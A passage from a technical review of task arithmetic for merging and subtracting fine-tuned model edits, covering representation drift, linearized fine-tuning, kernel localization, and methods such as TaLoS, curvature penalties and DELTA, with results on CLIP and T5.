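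This measure can detect a disturbance too small to change any answer, but it also registers changes that cannot affect the answer. CLIP's choice of class depends only on the direction of the image's list. If an edit changes a two-number image list from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the activation distance is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5, but the direction is the same, so the model chooses the same class. Conversely, a tiny change in direction can change the answer if the image is close to the boundary between two classes.

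Activation distance also has no natural scale, because one network's activations may be much larger than another's. A value of 12.5 is hard to interpret by itself, but distances inside and outside the task can be compared within the same model. Counting mismatches instead of measuring distances is one way to get a common scale. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) adapts disentanglement error to the part of the network that produces the activations, leaving out the task-specific parts that turn them into answers.

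### Representation drift

Activation distance compares a fine-tuned model with the pre-trained one. Representation drift is the corresponding measure for merging, and compares the activations on task 1's data before and after adding task 2's vector:

Δ(x) = ‖h(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) − h(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁)‖²

Porrello and colleagues show that this formula becomes much simpler in a linearized model. Let J(x) be the Jacobian, a table that holds the gradient of each activation with respect to every weight, computed at θ₀. Each vector adds its own separate term to the linearized activations, so adding task 2's vector changes them by exactly α₂J(x)τ₂. The drift is therefore

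Δ(x) = α₂² · ‖J(x)τ₂‖²

The drift does not depend on task 1's own vector, so one can predict how much τ₂ will disturb task 1 before fine-tuning a model on task 1. Doubling τ₂'s coefficient quadruples the drift. Software can compute the product J(x)τ₂ directly, without storing the enormous matrix J(x), with about as much compute as one extra run of the network.

In a linearized model, activation distance outside the task and representation drift differ only by a division by d, because adding τ₂ at full strength moves the activations by J(x)τ₂ whether or not τ₁ is already present. In an ordinary network, the two measures can differ greatly because the effect of τ₂ may depend on τ₁.

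Yoshida and colleagues combine the effects in both directions into one number for a pair of tasks, which they call the τ-Jacobian product, or τJp:

τJp = ½ · ( ‖τ_A·∇f(x_B; θ₀)‖² + ‖τ_B·∇f(x_A; θ₀)‖² )

Here x_A and x_B are inputs from the two tasks, and the researchers average over each dataset. They used linearized fine-tuning on the eight image tasks and merged the resulting vectors in pairs. Across the 28 pairs, τJp correlated negatively with normalized accuracy, at −0.80 for ViT-B/32, −0.84 for ViT-B/16 and −0.61 for ViT-L/14. In the largest model, differences in τJp therefore account for only about 37% of the variation in normalized accuracy. The 28 pairs are also not independent, since each vector appears in seven of them.

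Of the three task pairs that also have heatmaps, EuroSAT and RESISC45, which are closely related, had the highest τJp, at 10.1, compared with 4.1 for Cars and MNIST.

Yoshida and colleagues describe the link between τJp and disentanglement as causal. A τJp of zero guarantees that a linearized model has no disentanglement error, but having no disentanglement error does not guarantee a τJp of zero, because scores can move without changing any top answer. The guarantee also fails for ordinary networks, such as the two-weight model from the previous section. With b(x) = 0 and c(x) = −3, the gradient for the second weight is zero, so the formula gives zero drift on task 1. Yet adding the second vector changes the output from 2 to −1, so the drift measured directly is 9.

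Despite these limits, τJp and drift are useful because they need inputs but no labels, and they change smoothly with the weights. The number of changed answers changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimize during training, and several training methods penalize drift instead.

### Why the measures can disagree

If an edit leaves the activations before a fixed final layer unchanged, the scores stay the same. Identical scores give identical top answers, which give identical accuracy. None of these steps works in reverse, so an edit can change individual predictions without changing accuracy, or change activations without changing any predictions.

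Accuracy on a task can never change by more than the share of predictions that change, so a low disentanglement error guarantees that merging reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, at those coefficients. However, many predictions can change even when accuracy barely does. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) shows this in language models such as GPT-5.5, where adding irrelevant text to a question changes individual answers in ways that don't show up in overall accuracy. These changes are partly systematic, since each model's question-by-question changes in one random half of the data correlated with those in the other half, at between 0.22 and 0.90 depending on the model and the test.

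Accuracy can stay the same even when a model's predictions change, and how this happens depends on the number of possible answers. With two options, as in six of the seven text tasks, every changed prediction either fixes an error or introduces one, so accuracy stays the same only if the gains and losses cancel. This happens easily when a model is guessing. With many options, a model can also swap one wrong answer for another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. For text generators, Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the whole distribution over possible next words.

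Tests of addition and subtraction can also give different results. Sommariva and colleagues compared two training methods for ViT-B/32 that reached almost the same normalized accuracy when all eight task vectors were added, 98.2% and 98.3%. When the vectors were subtracted one at a time, accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell to 3.0% with the first method but only to 9.6% with the second. The second method had higher control accuracy, 62.1% compared with 60.6%, so part of the gap may come from a weaker subtraction. But the tests also have different requirements. Addition must preserve performance on eight known tasks, while subtraction must remove one skill and preserve accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

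## Does linearizing a model keep its edits localized?

Because a linearized model has no product terms, its edits can interfere with one another only if they are not localized. In experiments with CLIP, linearized models merged considerably better than ordinary ones, but their edits still affected other tasks' data.

### From a network to its linear approximation

A two-layer network shows what linearization keeps and what it drops. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight p, and the second multiplies the result by a weight q, so the output is p·q·x. Suppose pre-training left p at 2 and q at 3, so that the output for x = 1 is 6. If fine-tuning raises p by 0.1 and q by 0.2, the output becomes 2.1 × 3.2 = 6.72.

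A Taylor expansion divides this output into three parts:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀) + terms that multiply two or more weight changes

The first part is the pre-trained output, 6. The gradient is (3, 2), since a small rise in p raises the output by three times as much and a small rise in q raises it by twice as much. The second part is 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7, and the third is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The linearized model keeps only the first two parts, so it outputs 6 + 0.7 = 6.7.

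The approximation gets worse quickly as edits grow. If both weight changes were ten times as large, the linearized model would give 13 and the network 15. The second part would grow tenfold, from 0.7 to 7, but the error would grow a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2.

The linearized model is linear only in the weight changes. Its gradient comes from the full network and still depends on the input in a complicated way, so the model can learn complicated boundaries between classes. But the gradient for each input stays fixed at its pre-trained value. In an ordinary network, the gradient changes as the weights change, which gives fine-tuning more ways to fit a task.

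Fine-tuning the linearized model starts with a task vector of zeros and adjusts it with an ordinary training algorithm to reduce the loss on the linearized output. In 2023, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did this for CLIP's image encoder, using the same number of steps, batch size and learning rate as for ordinary fine-tuning. They kept CLIP's rescaling of each image's output vector to unit length, which is not linear but never changes the predicted class.

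### What linearization costs

Software computes τ·∇f(x; θ₀) as a Jacobian-vector product, without storing the gradients. As the input passes through the network, each layer computes both its usual pre-trained value and the change that the task vector causes in that value.

In the tiny network, the first layer gives a value of 2 and a change of 0.1. The second layer gives a value of 3 × 2 = 6 and a change of 3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. One pass produces both numbers, and their sum is the linearized output.

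Each layer of a linearized model does about twice the work, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice the computation and memory, and that running the finished model takes two to three times as long. Later measurements of training time are mostly close to this estimate, but the increase in memory was smaller. For ViT-B/32, Sommariva and colleagues measured 497 milliseconds per training step with linearization and 223 without. For ViT-L/14, they measured 1,914 and 988. Iurada and colleagues found a smaller difference for ViT-L/14, with 1.65 seconds for the linearized model and 1.23 for the standard one. In the two papers' measurements on CLIP, linearization raised peak training memory by 15% to 57%.

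The extra time needed to run the model matters more in the long term, because it recurs with every input. Sommariva and colleagues found that linearization made ViT-B/32 take twice as long to run and ViT-L/14 3.2 times as long. Users cannot avoid this slowdown by adding the finished task vector to the ordinary network, because the vector was optimized for a model without product terms.

### The neural tangent kernel

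Linearized fine-tuning has a second description, which makes it easier to see how training on one input affects another. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, defines a kernel as a function that measures the similarity between two inputs. The neural tangent kernel measures similarity by comparing the network's gradients:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

A training step on input x′ moves the weights along the gradient for x′. In a linearized model, this changes the output for x in proportion to the kernel k(x, x′). What the model learns from x′ therefore carries over strongly to x when the kernel is large, and not at all when it is zero.

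The word "tangent" refers to the linear approximation, which touches the network's true function at θ₀ as a tangent line touches a curve. In theory, as a network's layers become infinitely wide, the approximation becomes exact and stays exact throughout training. A real network can come close to this if fine-tuning changes its weights very little, in which case researchers say it trains in the linear regime.

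### Does CLIP already fine-tune in the linear regime?

Fine-tuning usually changes a pre-trained model's weights only slightly, so earlier researchers suspected that it stays in the linear regime and that this is why task vectors can be added. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this with post-hoc linearization, which applies CLIP's ordinary task vectors to a linearized version of the model. If CLIP had stayed in the linear regime, the linearized and original models would have performed about equally well.

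The linearized versions were clearly less accurate on their own tasks at all three model sizes. Dividing the merged models' accuracy by their normalized accuracy gives a rough estimate of the loss, about 20 points on average for ViT-B/32 and about 10 for ViT-L/14. The discarded terms therefore contributed a lot to what CLIP had learned.

Linearization also lowered the accuracy of the merged models, leaving the merged ViT-B/32 less than nine points above the unedited model. Merging ordinary fine-tuned models therefore also depends on the nonlinear part of the network.

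At the same time, linearization reduced interference. Normalized accuracy was higher, disentanglement error was low over a larger area of the heatmaps, and subtraction removed more of each target skill. The edits combined better but had less effect, because ordinary fine-tuning had optimized the vectors for the original nonlinear model.

### Fine-tuning the linearized model directly

Training the linearized model itself recovers most of the lost accuracy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that, for most tasks and model sizes, its accuracy on a single task was close to that of an ordinary fine-tuned model, though usually slightly lower. Judging by the heatmaps, the edits combined as well as those from post-hoc linearization. The table gives the results in percent.

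| Model | Method | Eight vectors added: accuracy | Eight vectors added: normalized accuracy | One vector subtracted: target accuracy | One vector subtracted: control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Non-linear fine-tuning | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 60.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | Post-hoc linearization | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 | 60.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | Linearized fine-tuning | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 | 60.8 |
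| ViT-B/16 | Non-linear fine-tuning | 75.5 | 80.0 | 19.2 | 64.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Post-hoc linearization | 65.0 | 85.2 | 10.8 | 64.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | Linearized fine-tuning | 81.3 | 86.0 | 11.3 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | Non-linear fine-tuning | 85.1 | 88.8 | 18.0 | 72.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | Post-hoc linearization | 75.2 | 90.0 | 12.1 | 71.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | Linearized fine-tuning | 88.5 | 93.5 | 7.9 | 72.5 |

Linearized fine-tuning gave more accurate merged models than non-linear fine-tuning at every size, and it removed more of the target skill for about the same damage to the control task. It gave the best merged accuracy on every dataset except SUN397. It also raised the merged accuracy of ConvNeXt, an image network that scans pictures with small filters, from 79.1% to 81.1%.

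Iurada and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Porrello and colleagues later reproduced the result. In their reruns, linearized fine-tuning raised the merged accuracy of ViT-B/32 by 4.4 to 5.5 points, compared with 5.1 in the original experiment. But linearized fine-tuning lowered merged accuracy in a classifier trained only on ImageNet's fixed categories, and it brought little or no gain for T5.

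Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues write that the advantage of linearizing progressively shrinks as CLIP gets larger. The gain in normalized accuracy did shrink steadily, from 8.9 points for ViT-B/32 to 6.0 for ViT-B/16 and 4.7 for ViT-L/14. The gains in average accuracy (5.1, 5.8 and 3.4 points) and the extra reductions in target accuracy (13.1, 7.9 and 10.1 points) were less regular. All three reruns also found a smaller gain in merged accuracy for ViT-L/14 than for ViT-B/32, at 2.1 to 3.5 points.

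Their explanation is that a larger model has more weights, so each needs to change less to fit the same task. The model then stays closer to its linear approximation even in ordinary fine-tuning. ViT-L/14's smaller loss from post-hoc linearization and the larger light areas in its heatmaps both fit this explanation.

Linearized models are also much less sensitive to edit strength. Adding all eight vectors at full strength severely damages an ordinary ViT-B/32. But when Porrello and colleagues did this with linearized fine-tuning, average accuracy was 76.7%, close to the 78.8% at the best α. One would expect this if product terms cause much of the damage to the ordinary network.

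### Why linearity is not enough

The result at full strength also shows that linearized edits are not localized. If they were, the merged linearized model would match each specialist exactly on its own task, and its normalized accuracy would be 100%. Porrello and colleagues measured 87.2% for ViT-B/32, 88.9% for ViT-B/16 and 94.8% for ViT-L/14. The shortfall must come from vectors that act on other tasks' inputs.

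A linearized model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose task A has a single training input, with gradient (1, 0), and fine-tuning on it produces the task vector (2, 0). The output on task A rises by 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, as intended. Now take an input from task B with gradient (0.6, 0.8). The same vector changes its output by

2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2

Suppose this output is a wrong answer's score minus the right answer's score, and that it starts at −1. The edit raises it to 0.2, so the model now gives the wrong answer. The vector for task A disturbs task B even though the model is perfectly linear and a vector for task B would add its own effect to this one.

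Halving α would reduce the disturbance to 0.6, and the model would again give the right answer, but it would also halve the intended effect on task A. In a linearized model, an edit's intended effect and its side effects are both proportional to α, so tuning α cannot reduce one without reducing the other. This helps explain why tuning did so little to improve the linearized models that Porrello and colleagues tested.

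The kernel gives the same result from the point of view of the training data. If training follows the gradients directly, the task vector is a weighted sum of the gradients for the training inputs x₁ to xₙ. The linearized model's output for any input x is then

f(x; θ₀) + β₁k(x₁, x) + … + βₙk(xₙ, x)

where the β values are weights set by training. In the example, the only training input has β = 2, and its kernel with the task B input is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, which again gives a change of 1.2. Nothing in this formula limits the change to inputs from task A. The edit spreads to every input whose gradient resembles those of the training data, unless the contributions cancel. The formula is an idealization for CLIP, because the researchers trained it with AdamW, an algorithm that rescales the step for each weight separately.

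### The localization constraint

In symbols, the constraint that Iurada and colleagues place on a task vector τₜ is

τₜ·∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every x in the data support of every other task

Geometrically, the task vector must be orthogonal, meaning perpendicular, to the gradient of every class score for every input from every other task.

In the two-weight example, the vector (2, −1.5) satisfies the constraint. It leaves the task B output unchanged (2 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 0) and still raises the task A output by 2. But gradient descent on task A would not find this vector, because the second weight has no effect on task A's output and so its gradient is zero. Changing the second weight is useful only because it cancels the side effect on task B, and the task A training data contain no information about that side effect.

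The constraint can also conflict with learning. If task B had a second input, with gradient (0.8, −0.6), only the zero vector would be orthogonal to both gradients, and task A could not be learned. A real network has many millions of weights, so far more directions are available, but each additional input and class can remove some of them. Tasks that use similar features are the hardest to separate, because their gradients point in similar directions.

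In a linearized model, one task's vector can change the outputs on another task's data even when the two task vectors are orthogonal. Ilharco and colleagues found that most of CLIP's task vectors are at least approximately orthogonal to each other. Suppose task B has two inputs with gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and that training weights them equally and produces the vector (0, 1.6). This vector is orthogonal to task A's vector, (2, 0), but adding task A's vector still changes the outputs for the two inputs by 1.2 and −1.2. The two gradients have opposite signs for the first weight, so their contributions to that weight cancel in task B's vector, but each output still depends on it.

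Liu and colleagues attribute the success of linearized fine-tuning to task vectors that are nearly orthogonal to one another. Their argument assumes that the gradient for a typical input points roughly along its task's vector, so that one can be substituted for the other. In the example, both gradients are fairly close to task B's vector, about 37 degrees away, but the interference is still substantial. Orthogonal task vectors may be a useful sign of low interference, but they don't guarantee it.

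Enforcing the actual constraint requires gradients from all the other tasks during fine-tuning. Iurada and colleagues consider this impractical when different people fine-tune models separately on private data, so they look for a way to approximate the constraint without sharing data. Others add a penalty on these side effects to linearized training, which removes most of the remaining interference.

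Direct measurements suggest that linearizing a model does not by itself ensure that its edits stay localized. Porrello and colleagues measured how far each task vector moved the linearized outputs for inputs from its own task and from other tasks. The shifts for own-task and other-task inputs were much less clearly separated after plain linearized fine-tuning than after training with such a penalty.

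Sommariva and colleagues measured linearity and localization separately in ordinary networks that they had trained to imitate linearized ones. To test linearity, they averaged the activations of the eight fine-tuned models and compared the result with the activations of a single model that had the average of their weights. The two are equal in a linear model. Imitating a linearized model reduced the difference the most, but a separate penalty did the most to keep activations unchanged on other tasks' data. When they removed only the penalty, the networks remained close to linear but lost much of their localization.

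### When does the kernel keep tasks apart?

The constraint applies to a particular task vector. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also asked what kind of kernel would allow localized edits in the first place. Their answer uses eigenfunctions, which are basic patterns that make up a kernel. Each eigenfunction φ gives every input a number, and the kernel is a weighted sum of their products:

k(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

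Any change that linearized fine-tuning can make to the output is a combination of these eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction is localized if it is zero for all inputs outside one task's data. If an edit uses only eigenfunctions localized on its own task, the change it makes is zero on every other task's data, so it cannot interfere with those tasks.

They are not necessary, because patterns that extend over several tasks can cancel. Take two inputs from task A and two from task B, and suppose the kernel has these two patterns among its eigenfunctions:

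| | First A input | Second A input | First B input | Second B input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| φ₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| φ₁ + φ₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither pattern is localized, but an edit that uses both equally changes only the outputs for task A, because φ₂ is the negative of φ₁ on task B's inputs and the two cancel there. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues show that localized eigenfunctions are necessary when such cancellation is impossible. Local linear independence rules it out by requiring that, within each task's data, no pattern is a combination of the others, apart from patterns that are zero there.

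Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues illustrate this with data spread evenly around a ring. For a simple, fully connected network before training, the eigenfunctions are waves that run all the way around the ring, so none is localized. The waves are also linearly independent on any stretch of the ring. The researchers conclude that such a network cannot perform task arithmetic on tasks that occupy separate stretches. This is correct for edits made of finitely many waves, but an infinite sum of waves can be zero on a whole stretch, as in the Fourier series of a single bump elsewhere on the ring. The example therefore does not rule out localized edits altogether.

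To find out whether CLIP has localized eigenfunctions, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues examined ViT-B/32 on RESISC45, the dataset of scenes seen from above, with Cars for comparison. They took 200 random training pictures from each dataset and calculated the kernel between the RESISC45 pictures and all 400. From the resulting table of numbers they estimated the eigenfunctions, and for each picture they added up the squares of their values:

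E(x) = φ₁(x)² + φ₂(x)² + …

This sum, called the local energy, was much higher for the RESISC45 pictures than for the Cars pictures. Other pairs of datasets gave similar results. The researchers concluded that CLIP has eigenfunctions localized on different tasks and that these make task arithmetic possible.

The measurement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the proposition requires the patterns to be zero on the other task and the experiment shows only that they are smaller there. The comparison also favors RESISC45, because its table includes the kernel of every RESISC45 picture with itself, while no Cars picture is compared with itself.

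This advantage alone can produce a large difference. For example, a kernel that equals 1 for a picture and itself and 0.5 for any two different pictures, whichever datasets they come from, contains no information about tasks. Yet with this kernel, the same procedure applied to 200 training pictures and 200 others gives a local energy of 0.9975 for each training picture and 0.0025 for each of the others.

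A randomly initialized network showed much weaker concentration than CLIP, so the measure responds to something that pre-training changes. A better baseline would be 200 RESISC45 pictures that were not among the first 200. If these had high energy and the Cars pictures had low energy, the patterns would follow the boundary between the tasks. If both sets had low energy, the experiment would mostly have separated the pictures used to build the table from all others.

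## Can training force an edit to stay on its target data?

To keep a linearized model's edits localized, a training method needs the gradients for the other tasks' inputs. It can estimate them from the other tasks' data, from statistics that summarize those data, or from a general dataset. Otherwise it has to assume something about the pre-trained model.

### TaLoS: training only low-sensitivity weights

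TaLoS (Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning), the method of Iurada and colleagues, relies on the assumption that a model pre-trained on a vast mixture of tasks uses its weights in a similar way on all of them. If so, a weight that barely affects the output on one task should barely affect the output on the others, and changing that weight should do little harm. TaLoS finds such weights using only the target task's data, then trains only those weights.

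Each weight gets a sensitivity score:

sⱼ = average over inputs x of E[ (∂ log p(y | x; θ₀) / ∂θⱼ)² ]

Here p(y | x; θ₀) is the probability that the pre-trained model assigns to answer y. E averages over answers drawn from the model's probabilities, so computing the score doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Squaring keeps positive and negative gradients from canceling. For example, if a weight's gradient is 0.1 on half of the inputs and −0.1 on the rest, the plain average is zero but the score is 0.01.

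These scores are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix F. A small change δ to the weights shifts the model's answer probabilities by about ½ δᵀFδ, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. TaLoS ignores the off-diagonal entries, which describe how changes to two weights combine.

TaLoS selects the weights in several rounds, a procedure called mask calibration. Each round scores the remaining weights and excludes the most sensitive ones. With four rounds and a final share of 10%, an exponential schedule would keep 56%, 32%, 18% and then 10% of the weights. TaLoS temporarily shrinks the excluded weights to nearly zero while it computes the next scores, because setting them to exactly zero could block a whole layer. It therefore computes the later scores on a heavily altered network, although the aim is to find weights that matter little in the original one.

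Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual, except that the excluded weights stay fixed. Iurada and colleagues chose the sparsity, meaning the share of fixed weights, by testing how well subtraction worked on held-out data, and the best value was between 90% and 99% depending on the task. That test also measures accuracy on the control task, so the method uses a little information from outside the target task.

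Most of the trained weights are in the attention layers' query and key matrices, which determine how much each image patch or word draws on the others.

A pruning test motivated the method. For each task, Iurada and colleagues set to zero the 10% of weights with the lowest scores on that task's data, then measured the pre-trained model's accuracy on every task. The models kept their zero-shot accuracy on all tasks, and adding random noise to the same weights gave similar results. However, fine-tuning is a harder test because it searches for changes that together have a large effect on the output. Also, on text tasks where T5 starts near chance, pruning can't lower accuracy much.

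Adding all eight image vectors gave ViT-B/32 an accuracy of 79.7% with TaLoS, 76.7% with linearized fine-tuning and 71.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. For ViT-L/14, TaLoS beat linearized fine-tuning by only 0.1 points. In subtraction, these two methods lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy on the task to be forgotten to nearly the same level, 11.0% and 11.2%.

TaLoS takes much less time and memory than linearized fine-tuning. For ViT-L/14, calibration and training together took an average of 12 minutes per task, of which calibration took about one. Linearized fine-tuning took 55 minutes and ordinary fine-tuning took 41. Peak memory was 7.8 GiB for TaLoS, 21.3 GiB for linearized fine-tuning, and 18.6 GiB for ordinary fine-tuning. For T5-Large, a training step took 0.49 seconds with TaLoS and 1.89 with linearization, and memory use was 12.1 GiB instead of 35.1. The finished model is an ordinary network,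 so it takes no extra time or memory to run.

Sommariva and colleagues got weaker results when they reran TaLoS. The merged ViT-L/14 reached 84.7% accuracy, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, instead of 88.4%. Subtraction lowered ViT-B/32's target accuracy only to 18.4%. The size of the edits may also have differed. Iurada and colleagues extended their search for α to 10 or more because their sparse task vectors were small, but in the rerun α = 1 was already far too strong, giving 53.3% accuracy on ViT-B/32. The method may therefore be sensitive to training settings.

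### What the TaLoS bound guarantees

In a linearized model, an edit's effect on one output is a sum with one product for each changed weight. Suppose that TaLoS trains k weights, that none of them changes by more than μ, and that none has a gradient larger than η on the inputs considered. Then

|τ·∇f(x; θ₀)| ≤ k · μ · η

Iurada and colleagues give a looser bound, with k² in place of k. They state it for inputs from the training task, where it limits the edit's intended effect. It limits side effects on another task only if the trained weights also have small gradients on that task, so the same weights must have low sensitivity for both tasks. In direct comparisons, the two tasks' low-sensitivity weights overlapped only partly, especially in T5-Small. Sensitivity scores are also averages, so a weight with a low score can still have a large gradient on a few unusual inputs.

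The bound is zero if k = 0 or η = 0, but as noted earlier, the model has then learned nothing.

The model learns only if many tiny contributions add up. Suppose TaLoS changes a million weights by 0.001 each and every gradient has size 0.001. Each weight contributes 0.000001, so the total is 1 if all the contributions have the same sign. Training gives them the same sign on the target data. On unrelated data the signs might be close to random, and the total would typically be around 0.001.

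This could explain how an edit can be both effective and localized, but the explanation doesn't depend on the weights being insensitive. Choosing insensitive weights shrinks an edit's effect everywhere, including on its target. If the gradients were ten times as large, the weights would need to move only a tenth as far to have the same effect on the target, with the same side effects.

Some of the benefit may come from greater linearity. Iurada and colleagues found that the gradients hardly changed during TaLoS fine-tuning of ViT-B/32. The fine-tuned models also performed about as well after post-hoc linearization on most image tasks, though not on GTSRB, MNIST or SVHN. But linearity cannot explain all of the benefit, because TaLoS had higher normalized accuracy than fully linearized fine-tuning on ViT-B/32 (90.7% compared with 85.9%).

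### Penalizing drift with data from other tasks

If the other tasks' data are available, training can reduce interference directly. Yoshida and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss of a linearized model. When training on task A, the model minimizes

loss on task A + β · average of ‖J(x)τ_A‖² over inputs x from the other tasks

The average is the representation drift that task A's vector, applied at full strength, would cause on the other tasks, and β is the weight on this average.

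In the two-weight example from the previous section, ordinary training on task A produced the vector (2, 0), which changed the task B output by 1.2. The penalty for this vector is 1.2² = 1.44. Lowering the second weight by 1.5 gives (2, −1.5), which has zero penalty and the same effect on task A.

Sommariva and colleagues found that the penalty raised the merged accuracy of a linearized ViT-B/32 from 78.9% to 85.6%, and its normalized accuracy from 89.8% to 98.2%. They also tested T5-Base on six natural language inference datasets, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. There the penalty raised merged accuracy from 76.4% to 82.5%. Normalized accuracy reached 100%, meaning the merged model matched the separate fine-tuned models.

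Data for some tasks may be unavailable during training because they are private and can't be shared, or because the tasks don't exist yet. Yoshida and colleagues report that their penalty still makes task arithmetic more robust when data from future tasks are unavailable.

### Replacing the data with a curvature matrix

Porrello and colleagues found a way to apply nearly the same penalty without sharing data. In a linearized model, the average drift is

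τᵀGτ, where G is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the other task's inputs

G is a table with one row and one column per weight. The owner of a dataset can compute it once, before anyone fine-tunes, and share it in place of the data. It is a curvature matrix, a type of matrix researchers have long used to speed up training, so good approximations already exist.

These are needed because G is enormous. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, and its part of G has about 348 billion entries. The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal, but the two-weight example shows why this can fail. For task B's single input, whose gradient is (0.6, 0.8),

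G = [0.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64]

with the semicolon separating the rows. The full matrix gives the harmful vector (2, 0) a penalty of 1.44 and the harmless vector (2, −1.5) a penalty of zero. The diagonal alone gives them 1.44 and 2.88, so it favors the harmful one. It can measure the importance of each weight but cannot register that two changes cancel. The sensitivity score in TaLoS is also a diagonal, so it has the same blind spot.

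Porrello and colleagues instead use Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which describes each layer with two much smaller tables:

G for one layer ≈ B ⊗ A

Table A records which signals tend to enter the layer together, and table B records how changes in the layer's outputs affect the network's final activations. The Kronecker product, ⊗, multiplies every entry of B by the whole of A. The penalty is large when an edit responds to signals that are common in the other tasks and changes layer outputs that those tasks depend on. For the layer above, the two tables together have about 1.2 million entries. The approximation ignores interactions between layers and treats a layer's incoming signals and output sensitivities as statistically unrelated.

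A linearized ViT-B/32 reached a merged accuracy of 78.8% without a penalty, 80.2% with the diagonal approximation and 86.0% with KFAC, the more accurate approximation. Computing the tables for all eight tasks took about four minutes, using 128 images from each task. Training took roughly a third as long as with the data-based penalty.

Storing a pair of tables for each task would take a lot of space when there are many tasks, so Porrello and colleagues sum all the A tables into one table and all the B tables into another. This is another approximation, because the product of the two sums also pairs one task's signals with another task's sensitivities. It lowered the score by 0.6 points on ViT-B/32 and did not lower it on ViT-B/16 or T5-Base.

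Subtraction with the penalty lowered target accuracy on ViT-B/32 to 3.4%, compared with 9.3% for linearized fine-tuning without a penalty, and accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, was also higher. However, the researchers note that their method avoids storing ImageNet for the penalty, which implies that the penalty included ImageNet's curvature. If so, the result shows that the method protects a task included in the penalty, but it is weaker evidence about tasks left out.

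On the six language inference datasets, the curvature penalty raised linearized T5-Base from 76.9% to 78.7%, while the data-based penalty reached 81.3%. The approximation therefore seems to lose more for text than for images.

The penalty also helps ordinary networks, where the formula for drift is only approximate. When Porrello and colleagues combined it with fine-tuning only the attention layers, merged accuracy on ViT-B/32 rose from 78.2% to 83.1%. Accuracy was still sensitive to edit strength and was 60.3% at α = 1.

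### DELTA: learning from a linearized teacher

The curvature penalty requires statistics from every other task before training starts. If someone adds a task later, the existing vectors need retraining to protect it. Sommariva and colleagues designed DELTA (DistillEd Linearized Task Arithmetic) to avoid this, and also to avoid the slow inference of linearized models. It works as follows:

1. Compute the curvature once on a large general dataset. For images, the researchers used a random 15% of ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. For text, they used 100,000 samples of C4, the web text used to pre-train T5.
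2. Fine-tune two copies of the pre-trained model side by side, a linearized "teacher" and an ordinary "student". Both learn the task with a penalty for drift on the general dataset.
3. At every step, also train the student to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer. For this comparison, scale both task vectors by the same random number between 0.5 and 1, so that the student imitates the teacher at different edit strengths.
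4. Discard the teacher and use the student's task vector as the edit.

The third step is a form of distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another. This step should make the student's outputs change almost linearly with its weights, which also makes the drift formula more accurate.

A DELTA training step for ViT-B/32 took 876 milliseconds, almost four times as long as an ordinary fine-tuning step, and used about twice as much memory. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary network of the same size.

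#### Addition and subtraction

On eight image tasks, the merged ViT-B/32 reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, and ViT-L/14 reached 92.7%, compared with 84.5%. Tuning α did not change either result. On 14 tasks, DELTA raised ViT-B/32's accuracy from 68.9% to 86.0%. It also slightly outperformed both linearized methods with drift penalties in all three tests, although it used no information about the particular tasks. One reason is that the ordinary student can fit each task better than a linearized model.

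For T5-Base on the six language inference datasets, DELTA raised accuracy from 78.2% to 82.4%, about the same as the data-based penalty did. But normalized accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 100% for that penalty, so DELTA's edits still interfered somewhat and its specialists were more accurate to begin with. The greatest benefit for T5 was robustness, since at α = 1 accuracy was 42.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 82.3% with DELTA.

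DELTA was less successful at subtraction. It lowered the target accuracy of ViT-B/32 to 9.6%, compared with 20.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 9.3% for plain linearized fine-tuning. On ViT-L/14, it lowered target accuracy to 11.7%, while plain linearized fine-tuning lowered it to 7.1%. DELTA did preserve more control accuracy on ViT-L/14, at 74.7% compared with 72.1%. This is partly to be expected because the control task, ImageNet, closely resembles the general dataset used in the penalty.

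The choice of general dataset mattered little. Replacing ImageNet-21k with the smaller ImageNet reduced ViT-B/32's accuracy from 88.3% to 88.0%. Replacing C4 with PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs, reduced T5-Base's accuracy from 82.4% to 81.3%.

#### Localization compared with linearity

Sommariva and colleagues plotted histograms of how far edits moved a model's activations. DELTA's edits clearly moved the activations for images from their own task and hardly moved them for images from the other seven. Ordinary fine-tuning separated the two groups much less. The penalty did not include the other seven datasets, so protection learned on general images carried over to more specialized ones. However, the own-task images came from the training set, and a model may change more on images it has trained on than on new ones, so held-out images would give a fairer comparison.

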